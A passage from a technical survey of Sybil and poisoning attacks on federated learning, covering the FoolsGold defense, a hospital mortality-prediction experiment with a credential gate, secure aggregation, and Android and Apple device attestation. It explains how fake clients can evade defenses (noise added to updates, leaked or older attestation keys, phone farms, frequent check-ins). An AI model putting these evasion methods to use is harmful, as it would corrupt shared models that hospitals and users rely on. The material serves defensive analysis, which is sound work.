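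3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, vᵢ. Wherever vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, it multiplies cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This "pardoning" step protects honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil, since the Sybil usually resembles other Sybils even more.
4. It sets αᵢ to 1 minus the client's highest remaining similarity, then divides every α by the largest one so that at least one client keeps its full weight.
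5. It replaces each α with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Values below about 0.38 become 0 and values above about 0.62 become 1, which prevents a large crowd of Sybils from adding up many small weights.

The server then multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Honest client A sends (1, 0) in every round, honest client B sends (0, 1), and two Sybils both send (1, −1). Without a defense, the updates add up to (3, −1), so the Sybils have reversed B's change to the second parameter.

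FoolsGold gives the Sybils a weight of 0 because their similarity to each other is 1. Client A's similarity to each Sybil is 0.71, which would normally reduce its weight to 0 as well. Pardoning lowers this similarity to 0.71 × 0.71 / 1 = 0.5, so A keeps a weight of 0.5. Client B resembles no other client and keeps a weight of 1. The weighted sum is (0.5, 1), so both parameters move in the direction of the honest clients' updates.

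Now suppose the model has two more parameters that barely affect its predictions. Each Sybil adds noise to a different one, so they send (1, −1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 2). The similarity between the Sybils drops to 0.33, below the 0.41 between each Sybil and client A. The weights become 0.87 for A and each Sybil, and 1 for B. The first two parameters change by about (2.6, −0.7), almost as much as they would with no defense.

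In a large model, the attacker doesn't need to put each Sybil's noise in separate parameters, because independent random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the noise is σ times as long as the part of the update that the Sybils share, the expected cosine similarity between their updates is about 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.5 when the noise and the shared part are equally long. An attacker would reuse each Sybil's noise in every round, because fresh noise would largely average out of the Sybil's history.

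Fung and colleagues tested a more efficient version, in which one Sybil adds a noise vector and another subtracts it. The noise cancels in the sum and leaves only the poison. On MNIST, this attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters but failed when it compared only the most influential 10% or fewer. At 1%, however, honest clients also began to look like colluders, and the model became less accurate. In deep networks, Fung and colleagues compare only the last layer, because the influence of earlier parameters is harder to judge.

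Sybils can also calculate how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned updates only when that similarity is low. With a very cautious similarity threshold of 0.01, this attack needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client that opposed it, whereas attacking an undefended system takes only slightly more than one. The tenfold increase is an obstacle if clients are expensive to obtain, but not if enrollment is open.

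*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), by the same three researchers, acknowledges that FoolsGold does not defend well against coordinated Sybils. It also mentions that device-specific keys or CAPTCHAs could keep Sybils out, but assumes the system has no such checks or the attacker can bypass them.

FoolsGold also has a problem in phone-based systems because the server must recognize a client to build up its history. If phones are anonymous and each takes part only once, each history is a single noisy update. An attacker can also retire Sybils and enroll new ones.

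Inspecting updates can make the model less accurate even when it weakens attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests, FoolsGold reduced the average success rate of attacks that manipulate training data from 76.7% to 47.9%. But the model's overall accuracy averaged 49.9%, compared with 89.6% under plain averaging.

### Ten hospitals and up to fifteen Sybils

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared several of these defenses with an enrollment barrier. They trained a small neural network to predict which patients died in the hospital (2.16% did), using 546,028 adult hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified patient records. They divided the admissions among ten simulated hospitals, and in one of the random splits the hospitals' death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

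Every participant took part in all 50 rounds. Starting in round 10, the researchers added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of participants. Each Sybil claimed to have as many training records as the average honest hospital. The researchers gave Krum and the trimmed mean the true number of Sybils, as far as their formulas allowed.

The barrier was a credential gate, in which a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks that a hospital is real and signs a credential for its blockchain address. In each round, the hospital records a fingerprint of its update on the blockchain. A program there accepts fingerprints only from addresses with credentials, and the server averages only the updates that match an accepted fingerprint.

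The main measure was AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Without an attack, the gate with plain averaging scored 0.874 and the median scored 0.893.

**Identical Sybils.** In the simplest attack, all Sybils sent the same random vector. Plain averaging fell to 0.568 at a 33% Sybil share. The median, trimmed mean and Krum worked while Sybils were a minority but failed at 50% and 60%. Norm clipping scored 0.880 at 50% but only 0.435 at 60%, because its limit was the median update length, which at 60% was the length of a Sybil's update. FoolsGold gave the Sybils no weight and stayed at 0.888 at every share.

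When each Sybil added its own noise, as strong as the shared vector, FoolsGold fell to 0.464 with only five Sybils. The honest hospitals' updates reflected the same medical patterns, so they resembled each other more than the Sybils' updates did, and FoolsGold penalized them instead. The Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26. Tertulino and colleagues left out FoolsGold's optional step that gives influential parameters more weight, so the full version might have done better.

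The same noise made the attack less effective against other rules. With ten Sybils, the median scored 0.792 and Krum 0.897. When the noise was 10% or 30% as strong, Krum and FoolsGold both scored about 0.89, but the median scored 0.500 because the model gave every patient the same risk. No noise level defeated every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose a noise level suited to it.

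The label-flipping Sybils trained the current model on 5,000 real records from an honest hospital's training set, with the labels for death and survival swapped. Having real data made them more capable than ordinary fake clients. The table shows the resulting AUC.

| Defense | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
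| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credential gate, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

With ten Sybils, the three robust rules and norm clipping scored between 0.113 and 0.202, so the models usually ranked survivors as more likely to die than patients who died. Half of the participants had inverted labels, and the updates alone did not show which half was right. FoolsGold worked because the Sybils started from the same model and trained toward the same inverted goal, which made their updates similar. Tertulino and colleagues did not test label-flipping Sybils that also added noise, which might have defeated FoolsGold too.

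### Why the gate succeeded, and what it missed

The gate kept the model's performance almost unchanged under all three attacks. With identical Sybils, the AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack, and the gate accepted none of the 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training.

This success largely follows from the experiment's premises that the issuer is honest and that nobody has stolen its signing key. The Sybils have no credentials, so the gate excludes them whatever they send. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that these results hold "by construction" and that the experiments only confirm that the software enforces the rule.

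The comparison with the aggregation rules is therefore uneven. Those rules were tested with Sybils among the participants, whereas the issuer had identified the real hospitals before training began. In practice, an attacker would have to deceive or corrupt the issuer, and the experiment does not measure how hard that is.

The gate also cannot stop a hospital that has a valid credential and poisons its own updates. When the largest hospital flipped its labels, the average AUC over three runs fell from 0.872 to 0.746. Two of the runs were barely affected, but the third fell to 0.480. When the two largest hospitals both flipped their labels, the average fell to 0.411, and two of the three runs ended at about 0.2. Large hospitals can do this much damage because plain averaging gives more weight to clients with more records.

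Using the median after the gate solved this problem. The AUC was 0.894 with one malicious hospital and 0.893 with two. It was also 0.893 when 5, 10 or 15 Sybils without credentials tried to join, whereas the median alone collapsed with ten. The gate prevents Sybils from becoming a majority, and the median can tolerate one or two malicious hospitals out of ten. Tertulino and colleagues recommend this combination, but they did not test it against insiders who collude or optimize their updates to get past the median.

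A consortium could do this without a blockchain. The same issuer could sign ordinary digital certificates, like those that identify websites, and the server could admit only hospitals that have one. Tertulino and colleagues say that this would exclude Sybils just as well at negligible cost. They estimated the blockchain's fees at about $28 per round on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network that runs on top of it. The blockchain's advantage is a shared record of who was admitted, which is useful if the hospitals don't trust a single operator.

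Institutional credentials suit cross-silo systems because public authorities already license hospitals and there are few hospitals to check. No comparable authority licenses phone users, so anonymous phone-based systems need a substitute such as device attestation.

### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

FoolsGold and the robust rules both need to compare individual updates, but secure aggregation hides these from the server. In the two-parameter example above, the server would learn only that the four updates add up to (3, −1). Four honest clients that each sent (0.75, −0.25) would produce the same total. The masked updates look like random numbers, so even identical updates from two Sybils would appear unrelated.

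Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol to protect users from a prying server and assumed that users follow it honestly. For FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues instead assume that the server is trustworthy and can see every update. *FedGT* (2023), which proposes a way to identify malicious clients despite secure aggregation, describes the added privacy as coming "at the expense of camouflaging adversaries".

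Differential privacy can also make fake clients (Sybils) harder to detect, because a Sybil's noise is less conspicuous when honest clients add random noise to their updates. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) reports that defenses against poisoning have difficulty detecting Sybils when differential privacy is used.

In principle, the server could run its checks on the hidden updates without decrypting them, but this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that the steps of such a computation must not reveal anything. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but a program working on hidden numbers often has to go through every digit, because stopping early would reveal where they differ. Medians require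 many such comparisons for every parameter, and a model can have millions of parameters.

Their own design gives up some privacy to avoid this. It scores each update by its cosine similarity to the sum of all updates, discards those below a threshold and produces a cryptographic proof that the server applied the rule correctly. Other participants can check the proof without seeing the updates, but the server sees all of them. Lesaignoux and colleagues thought that hiding the updates from the server as well would be too much for one paper. The design is for cross-silo systems and assumes that no more than half of the clients are malicious.

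Other researchers limit what the server learns or verifies about each update. In *RFLPA* (2024), the server learns a single dot product for each update, a number that depends on how closely two vectors point in the same direction. FoolsGold would need a dot product for every pair of clients, or 499,500 in a round with 1,000 clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions a way to approximate the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, by running secure aggregation several times. Like other medians, the geometric median still requires an honest majority.

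*Armadillo* (2025) is a secure aggregation protocol that still delivers a result when some clients misbehave. It can be combined with input validation, such as a proof that each hidden update is within a norm bound. But an update within the bound can still be harmful. In the hospital experiment with five label-flipping Sybils, norm clipping scored 0.737, no better than plain averaging at 0.741.

A credential check doesn't depend on the content of updates, so it can work alongside secure aggregation. The median can do so only with the heavy computations described above. Hospitals that want to hide their updates from the server would therefore probably have to give up the combination of check and median that worked best in Tertulino and colleagues' experiment. With only the check and plain averaging, one hospital with flipped labels could still ruin the model.

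## How device and app attestation works

Through device attestation, a phone can get a credential from the companies that build it, similar to the one a hospital can get from a licensing board. This is also called remote attestation because a remote party checks the signed evidence. An app integrity check adds evidence that the app contacting the server is the developer's unmodified version. Phones usually provide both kinds of evidence together.

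The standard names for the roles come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body. The attester, here the phone, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party, here the training server, uses the result to decide whether to accept the phone as a client.

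The verifier must trust the companies that designed the phone's security hardware and installed its keys. The relying party must also trust the verifier to apply a sensible policy. The phone's owner must trust whoever receives the evidence, which on Android can include the phone's serial number. One organization can be both verifier and relying party, for example when a developer's own server examines the evidence.

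### One attestation, step by step

Android's key attestation is the easiest system to understand because the server receives all the evidence. A phone that supports it has a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from ordinary software. Some phones also have a separate security chip, which Android calls StrongBox. This hardware holds an attestation key, and a chain of certificates connects the key to a root certificate that Google controls.

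The procedure below combines the server instructions in Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* with the technical description in the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*.

1. The training server sends the app a challenge, a random value that it uses only once.
2. The app has the protected hardware create a new pair of cryptographic keys, and passes the challenge along. The private key stays in the hardware.
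3. The hardware produces a certificate for the new key. It contains the challenge, the kind of hardware that holds the key, the state in which the phone booted, the dates of its security patches and the identity of the app. The hardware signs the certificate with its attestation key.
4. The app sends the server this certificate and the ones above it in the chain.
5. The server checks that each certificate correctly signs the next and that the chain starts at one of Google's published roots.
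6. It looks up every certificate in the chain on Google's list of revoked ones.
7. It compares the contents with its own requirements, such as the right challenge, a locked phone, a recent security patch and the expected app.

The challenge prevents replay. An attacker can't record one successful attestation and reuse it for a thousand fake clients, because the server sends each client a different challenge.

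The signatures matter because anyone can write a certificate with the right contents, but they only protect against forgery if the signing key is secret. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 have no hardware attestation, so Android imitates it in software and signs with a key that anyone can read in its public source code. The resulting certificates look similar to hardware-backed ones, but an attacker could have made them on a laptop.

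An attacker with one genuine phone can have its hardware certify a new key, then use that key to sign a further certificate with invented contents. Every signature in the longer chain is valid. Under Google's instructions, the server should therefore trust only the attestation statement closest to the root and ignore any that follow.

The boot state matters because the protected hardware gets the app's name, version and signing certificate from the operating system instead of inspecting the app itself. A modified system could therefore give the training app's identity to any program. The bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, protects against this when it is locked by starting only a system whose signature it can verify. If an attacker unlocks it to install a modified Android, the attestation certificate will contain the false app identity, but it will also show that the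 phone is unlocked, so the server can reject it.

These steps verify a key but not the model updates sent later. If the server checks phones only when they enroll, an attacker can pass the check with a genuine phone and then send an update from a different machine. To prevent this, the app has to sign each update with the attested key.

### Where the attestation keys come from

Manufacturers traditionally installed attestation keys in the factory, and each batch of phones shared one key. Sharing protects privacy because the key doesn't identify an individual phone, but it also means that revoking a leaked key affects every phone that uses it. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait longer if the affected phones can securely receive new keys, and it also considers how many devices the revocation would affect.

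Remote key provisioning, which arrived with Android 12, replaces the factory keys. Phones download separate short-lived certificates for each app, and Google can revoke a single device without affecting others. According to Google, leaks of attestation keys affect only the older method. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning. The Android Open Source Project says Android 15 also required it, but Google says it was optional in that version.

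On February 1, 2026, a new root certificate also began signing certificates for phones with remote provisioning, and from April 10 those phones used it exclusively. Phones with factory keys cannot switch and still use the old root, so a training server has to accept both. A server that accepted only the old root would have started rejecting the newest and best-protected phones.

As long as a server accepts the factory keys in older phones, an attacker can use a leaked one and avoid the stronger method altogether. Because people replace their phones slowly, this option will remain for years.

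### Play Integrity: Google as the verifier

Google's Play Integrity API provides a ready-made verdict for the many developers who prefer not to examine certificate chains themselves. The app sends Google a request, and Google evaluates the phone, the app and the user's account. Google then returns an attestation token, which the app forwards to the developer's server. The server obtains the decrypted verdict and determines how to respond.

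The request includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data being protected. A training app could hash its model update together with a challenge from the server, so that the verdict would apply only to that update.

The verdict's fields, which Google's *Integrity verdicts* describes in detail, cover three main things. The app check passes if the app and its signing certificate match a version that Google Play distributes. The account check passes if the user installed or updated the app from Google Play. It returns only "licensed", "unlicensed" or "unevaluated", so the server doesn't learn how old the account is or whether a person owns it. The device check returns one or more labels, which form tiers. On Android 13 and later they mean the following:

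- **Basic:** The phone has an attestation key that leads to Google's root. Its bootloader may be unlocked and its operating system modified.
- **Device:** The phone is a model that Google has certified, its bootloader is locked, and it runs the manufacturer's certified system.
- **Strong:** The phone meets the device tier and has had security updates within the past year for all parts of its system.

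A phone that meets none of the device tiers gets an empty label. The tiers depend on the same hardware evidence as key attestation, while Google checks the app and account against Google Play's records.

The dependence on hardware is fairly recent. Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet, which used hardware evidence where it was available and otherwise relied on measurements of the phone's software. An attacker who controls the operating system can try to falsify those measurements. SafetyNet gave two yes-or-no verdicts, according to Google's documentation. The stricter one required a certified device, and the looser one mainly looked for signs of tampering.

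Google (2024) announced stricter rules for Play Integrity in December 2024, and they took effect for all apps in May 2025. On Android 13 and later, every tier now requires hardware evidence, and the strong tier also requires a security update from the past year. However, Google can use other signals to issue a temporary device verdict when hardware evidence is unavailable, according to its *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*.

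Phones running Android 12 and earlier face looser requirements. Their strong tier needs hardware proof of the boot state but no recent update, and their device tier accepts software evidence when there is no hardware attestation. The same label can therefore represent quite different evidence on old and new phones. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* ranks the strong tier on an old phone alongside the device tier on a new one.

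A server has to take the Android version into account, and not every policy is strict about older versions. A guideline from Germany's interior ministry (BMI) for the country's digital identity wallet requires the strong tier on Android 13 and later but accepts the device tier on Android 9 to 12, so an attacker would probably use a phone running one of the older versions.

#### Verdict or evidence?

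*Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation*, by the Austrian security company A-SIT Plus, argues against Play Integrity because Google learns of every request, sets the criteria and can change them, while the developer never sees the underlying evidence. With plain key attestation, the server contacts Google only occasionally, to download the list of revoked certificates, and the developer can explain exactly why the server rejected a phone.

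The company's argument about privacy and control seems right. In federated learning, a request to Google for every update would reveal which phones were training and when, although not what they learned. But the company oversimplifies when it describes Play Integrity's verdict as pass or fail, because the verdict has several fields and tiers. Play Integrity also compares the installed app with Google Play's records, which key attestation does not do. With key attestation, developers have to compare the app's signing certificate with their own, which is easy enough for a single app.

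By default, an app can make only 10,000 Play Integrity requests per day across all its users. If every update had its own token, a training run of 1,000 rounds with 300 phones per round would need 300,000 tokens, which would take 30 days to request at that limit. Developers who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit.

Google advises developers not to use the service as their only protection against abuse. Google (2025) reports that apps using its integrity features have 80% less unauthorized usage on average than other apps, but this figure is hard to apply to federated learning. The developers of the two groups of apps may differ in how much they invest in security, and unauthorized use of a game or a payment app is a different problem from an attacker who enrolls clients in a training run.

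### Apple's App Attest and DeviceCheck

Apple's App Attest divides the work between Apple and the developer. It has two stages, one that happens once per installation and one that the app can repeat for every request.

In the first stage, the app has the Secure Enclave, Apple's protected hardware, create a key pair. The developer's server supplies a challenge. The phone then sends data from the Secure Enclave to Apple, including a snapshot of the device's hardware properties at boot. Apple's service validates the data and returns an attestation, which the app passes to the developer's server (Apple, *Secure your apps with App Attest*, 2026).

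The server then makes its own checks, which Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* sets out. It verifies that the certificates lead to Apple's root, and computes

nonce = SHA-256(authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(challenge))

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The authenticator data include a fingerprint of the app's identity and of the new key. Apple's certificate contains its own copy of the nonce, so if the two match, the attestation belongs to this challenge, this app and this key. The server also checks that the key's usage counter is at zero and then stores the public key.

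In the second stage, the app signs individual requests with the attested key. Apple calls these signatures assertions. A training app could sign each model update this way. Each assertion includes a counter that goes up every time, so the server can reject a copy of an old one.

Apple describes assertions as local operations that don't involve its servers, although A-SIT Plus writes that Apple learns about every assertion as well as every attestation. If Apple's description is correct, App Attest reveals much less about training than a fresh Play Integrity token for every update would. Apple would learn that a phone had enrolled a key for an app, but not when the phone contributed to training.

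Apple extended App Attest in 2026. From iOS 27 on, attestations and assertions include the app's version and a code for how it was launched, which distinguishes App Store apps from test versions and from apps signed by a developer. App Attest also became available on Macs with macOS 27. The server can confirm that a Mac had two protections active: full security mode, which verifies the operating system, and System Integrity Protection, which blocks unauthorized changes to it.

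On iPhones, the server gets no comparable boot-state field and has to rely on Apple's own checks. According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, a modified app on an unmodified iPhone cannot produce valid assertions, but an attacker who modifies the operating system might get around this. Apple considers such an attack difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud. However, one modified phone could pose a serious poisoning risk if it produced valid assertions for many fake clients.

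Apple uses the name DeviceCheck for both a wider framework and an older, simpler service within it. To use the service, the app obtains a temporary token and the developer's server sends it to Apple, which can confirm that the token came from that developer's app on an Apple device. The server can also store two bits of data about the device with Apple, for example to mark it as fraudulent. Apple's *DeviceCheck* presents this as information for a risk assessment. Unlike App Attest, the service doesn't give the app a key for signing its updates, so by itself it is a weaker enrollment barrier.

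### Why an ordinary emulator should fail

An emulator can run the training app and report any model name. It can also generate keys and fill in a certificate exactly as a real phone would. But it lacks an attestation key certified by Google, so its certificate chain cannot start at Google's root.

An attacker can't make an emulator pass by copying a certificate from a real phone, because the old certificate contains the wrong challenge and the emulator doesn't have the phone's private key for signing updates. The attacker would have to extract a key from protected hardware, obtain a leaked one, or have a real phone answer for the emulator each time. The Android Open Source Project rates the trusted execution environment as highly resistant to remote attacks but only moderately resistant to someone with direct access to the hardware. StrongBox is highly resistant to both, so a server could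 require it, but this would exclude phones without the extra chip.

Play Integrity gives the same result on Android 13 and later. Even its basic tier requires a key that traces back to Google's root certificate, so an ordinary emulator gets an empty label. The exception is Google's own platform for playing Android games on a PC, which gets a separate "virtual" label, but only for apps that their developers release on that platform. A training server has no reason to accept that label.

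An emulator has a better chance of passing the device tier if it poses as a phone with Android 12 or earlier. On those versions, the tier can fall back on software evidence, so the attacker has to deceive Google's software checks rather than forge a signature. This is presumably easier but still not trivial, since SafetyNet's documentation already listed emulators as failing both of its verdicts. A server can prevent this fallback by requiring the strong tier on those versions.

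The basic tier indicates that a physical phone was involved, but Google cannot guarantee that the phone isn't acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android. A rooted phone, whose owner has taken full control of the operating system, can also qualify. This tier is therefore not much use for keeping out fake clients.

### What a passing verdict establishes

The table assumes that the server makes all the recommended checks, including checks for a locked bootloader in key attestation and for the device tier in Play Integrity.

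| | Android key attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized physical device | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locked boot with the maker's system | Yes | Yes, with hardware proof on Android 13 and later | Apple checks device data; the server sees security settings only on Macs |
| Expected app | Yes, if the system is intact | Yes | Yes, if the system is intact |
| A person uses the phone | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
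| The training data are real | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Different parties own the phones | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Android can partly verify that a person is present, because a developer can create a key that works only after a fingerprint scan or the press of a physical button. But phones train when they are idle and charging, usually with nobody there. Asking users to approve each update would defeat the purpose of training in the background, and an attacker with many phones could still press the buttons by hand.

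Attestation doesn't cover the training data, which the app takes from its user. Someone can type nonsense into an unmodified keyboard app, and the app will train on it. The app check would still limit attackers, however. PoisonedFL and MPAF send updates that no training process would produce, and an unmodified app can't send them. If the server ties every update to the attested app, an attacker who can't defeat the phone's protections can only influence the update through false training data, which gives much less control over it.

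The last row matters most for Sybil attacks. Each attestation covers only one device. A thousand phones in a warehouse can each have genuine hardware, a locked bootloader and the correct app, so all of them pass, just as they would if they belonged to a thousand different people. With attestation, an attacker who could previously create fake clients with a free program needs access to a real phone, or to something that can pass attestation as one. Attestation doesn't limit how many phones one party can own, but Apple and Google offer ways to recognize or count a device's repeated requests, which can limit how many clients each phone supports.

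### Which genuine users are excluded

Every requirement also turns away some genuine clients. On Android, the affected groups are fairly clear:

- Phones without Google Play cannot use Play Integrity at all.
- Phones with an alternative operating system fail the device and strong tiers, even if the owner has locked the bootloader again and the system is secure. Key attestation is more flexible, because the server can choose to trust that system's signing key.
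- Rooted or unlocked phones can reach only the basic tier.
- Phones that have had no security update for a year fail the strong tier on Android 13 and later.
- Users who install the app from outside Google Play fail the account check.

Google estimates that its May 2025 changes removed about 0.4% of positive verdicts at the device tier, 2.5% for account licensing and 14.5% at the strong tier. These are averages that vary by app, and they exclude phones that already failed before the changes. Still, requiring hardware proof seems to remove very few positive verdicts on recent phones, and most of the loss seems to come from requiring recent updates.

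Some company phones also had trouble, including those enrolled by QR code, NFC or Google's zero-touch setup, according to the notice for business customers in Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*.

Apple has published no similar figures in its App Attest documentation. App Attest requires iOS 14 or later, which excludes few iPhones today, but it doesn't work in most app extensions, which are small programs that run inside other apps. Third-party iPhone keyboards are among the unsupported extensions, so a keyboard's companion app would presumably have to handle the attestation. This complicates federated learning for keyboards, one of its best-known uses.

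Excluding genuine clients has two drawbacks for training. First, the excluded phones are not a random sample. Phones without recent updates are often older or cheaper, so a model trained without them may work less well for their owners. Second, an attacker needs fewer fake clients to reach a given share of a smaller population. If a stricter rule removed 14.5% of 10 million genuine clients, an attacker would need 950,000 fake ones for a 10% share instead of 1,111,111. This advantage to the attacker is small compared with the cost of making each fake client pass the stricter check.

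Google and Apple both advise developers not to simply block everyone who fails attestation. Google recommends different responses for different tiers, and Apple suggests limited access with closer monitoring. A training server could follow this advice by reserving a small part of each round for phones in the lower tiers. This would keep their users represented while limiting how much of the round any fake clients among them could fill. The reserved part would have to be very small, since the PoisonedFL attack already broke most defenses on CIFAR-10 when fake clients made up 4.8% of all clients.

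## What deployed systems check and how they limit repeat participation

Google, Microsoft, Meta and a group of Apple researchers have described how phones can prove to a federated system that they are genuine, usually in a paragraph or two of a longer paper. Google, Meta and the Apple group also want to verify a phone without learning which one it is. But a server that can't recognize individual phones may be able to confirm that a phone is genuine without being able to detect that it has already contributed 50 times.

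### The documented checks

Google has used attestation in federated learning since at least 2019. Bonawitz and colleagues chose Android's remote attestation because they had ruled out a user login, and they expected it to give "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They noted that someone could still steer the model with a farm of uncompromised phones, but left that problem outside the scope of their paper.

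According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), each request from a phone running the keyboard app carries an API key, which is not specific to the device, and an attestation token meant to keep out botnets. The token comes from an internal Google service similar to Play Integrity and contains no device identifier. The training service uses it only to check with the attestation backend that the client is intact, and doesn't store, log or analyze it. Before combining the updates, the service discards the token, the API key and connection details such as the phone's IP address. The paper doesn't specify which verdict a phone needs, so it's unclear whether Gboard accepts the weaker evidence that older phones provide.

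*Project Florida* (Madrigal Diaz, Manoel and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft platform that other developers can use to add federated learning to their apps. A device must present an attestation certificate before it can join a training task, and an authentication service decides whether the device meets the criteria. The platform has built-in support for Google's Play Integrity and Huawei's SysIntegrity, which presumably helps with Huawei phones that lack Google Play. It also runs on laptops and tablets and has client libraries for languages such as Python and JavaScript, but the paper names no ready-made check for those clients. If a developer admitted them without one, an attacker could use such a client to avoid the phone checks.

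Meta has documented its checks for federated analytics, which computes statistics across phones instead of training a model. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Meta's system on nearly 100 million Android phones. The phones authenticate through Meta's Anonymous Credentials Service, which confirms that a request comes from an accepted client without revealing which one. According to Meta's *de-identified authentication* (2022), clients, such as Facebook and Instagram users, first obtain a credential over an authenticated channel, so the credential seems to verify an account rather than a phone's hardware. Meta described keeping fraudulent model updates out of federated learning as a potential use of the service, but neither document shows that Meta uses it for training models.

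In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), Talwar, Jina and colleagues at Apple propose a design in which each contribution carries an anonymous token based on device attestation. They don't say which parts of the design Apple uses. Eichner and colleagues at Google write that Apple has not open-sourced the client or server code of its federated system.

The public evidence is least clear for Android's own open-source system. Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* lists the steps of a training round: the phone downloads an encryption key, checks in, trains and uploads an encrypted update. None of these steps requires the phone to prove that it is genuine, but the explanation may omit a check that the system performs. Google's *OnDevicePersonalization Module*, which contains the source code, includes a change titled "Refactor authentication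 flow" that the developers tested on the federated compute services. The system therefore has some kind of authentication, but it isn't clear from the title what is checked.

### Servers that attest to phones

In the Android explainer, attestation applies to the server. The program that combines the updates must attest to independent key holders before it receives the keys to decrypt the updates. Meta's analytics system is similar. Its server runs in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, and sends each phone signed evidence of the program it is running. The phone compares this evidence with the published version and sends its data only if they match.

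The confidential computing design by Eichner and colleagues also has the server attest to the phone. This protects users from a dishonest operator but doesn't keep out fake clients. An emulator can check the server's evidence as a phone would, or skip the check, and then upload a poisoned update.

Eichner and colleagues say they don't verify the phone's computation in the same way because suitable trusted hardware isn't widely available on phones and the training code has to run inside apps that may be proprietary. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists as a goal for 2025 onward that clients and servers verify each other's code by remote attestation. It describes verifying the code on devices until then as "possible but difficult". Google was already using Android attestation in 2019, but Daly and colleagues seem to mean a stricter standard, under which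 users and outside auditors could also confirm exactly which code was running.

### Why an anonymous service cannot count contributions

Suppose a server receives 300 updates, each with a valid attestation token that contains no identifier. The updates may have come from 300 phones, or from one phone that requested 300 tokens. The single-use challenges described earlier stop a client from reusing an old token, but not from requesting a new one for each update. If the server also deletes every token, it can't detect whether the same phone returns an hour later.

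Android's attestation certificates are a poor substitute for a device identifier, because a server can't reliably count phones from them. If it could, it could also track the phones. Google (2022) explained that phones with remote key provisioning replace their keys regularly, so one phone can look like several over time. Older phones with the same factory key, by contrast, all look like one phone.

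### How frequent check-ins raise the round share

Suppose N genuine clients check in r_g times a day on average, and M fake clients check in r_f times a day. Google's 2019 system picked clients by reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number at random from a stream of arrivals. If every check-in has the same chance of selection, the attacker's expected round share is

M r_f / (M r_f + N r_g)

If 1,000,000 genuine clients and 10,000 fake ones check in equally often, the fake clients account for 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%, of check-ins. If the fake clients check in ten times as often as the genuine ones, their share rises to 100,000 / 1,100,000, or about 9.1%. An attacker whose fake clients checked in only as often as genuine ones would need 100,000 of them to reach that share.

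| Fake clients among 1,000,000 genuine | Same check-in rate | 10 times as often | 100 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |

If genuine phones check in once a day, a fake client in the last column checks in about every 14 minutes, which is easy for an emulator. Bonawitz and colleagues describe how Google's server manages traffic by suggesting when phones should reconnect. Phones try to follow the suggestion, but a fake client can ignore it.

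A participation cap limits how often one device or account may contribute, but its effect depends on what it counts. A run of 1,000 rounds with 300 clients each, spread over ten days, has 300,000 places. With a 9.1% share, 10,000 fake clients would fill about 27,000 of those places, or about 2.7 each, so a cap of one contribution per day would rarely stop them.

A cap of one contribution per run would work better, because it would limit the fake clients to 10,000 places, or 3.3% of the total. That is still more than three times their share of the population, because most genuine phones would never be selected during the run, while nearly every fake client could get a turn by checking in often enough.

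To bring the attacker back to about 1%, the server would have to limit check-ins so that fake clients couldn't enter the draw more often than genuine ones. This is more work than limiting contributions, because if genuine phones check in once a day, the server has to handle about a million check-ins a day to fill 30,000 places.

### Limits that the phone enforces

The simplest way to count contributions without identifying phones is to have each phone keep its own count. In the system of Eichner and colleagues, the client software records past contributions in a log on the phone, which the server never sees. Before accepting a task, the software checks the log against the task's rules, which might allow one contribution every 24 hours or only one during the whole task.

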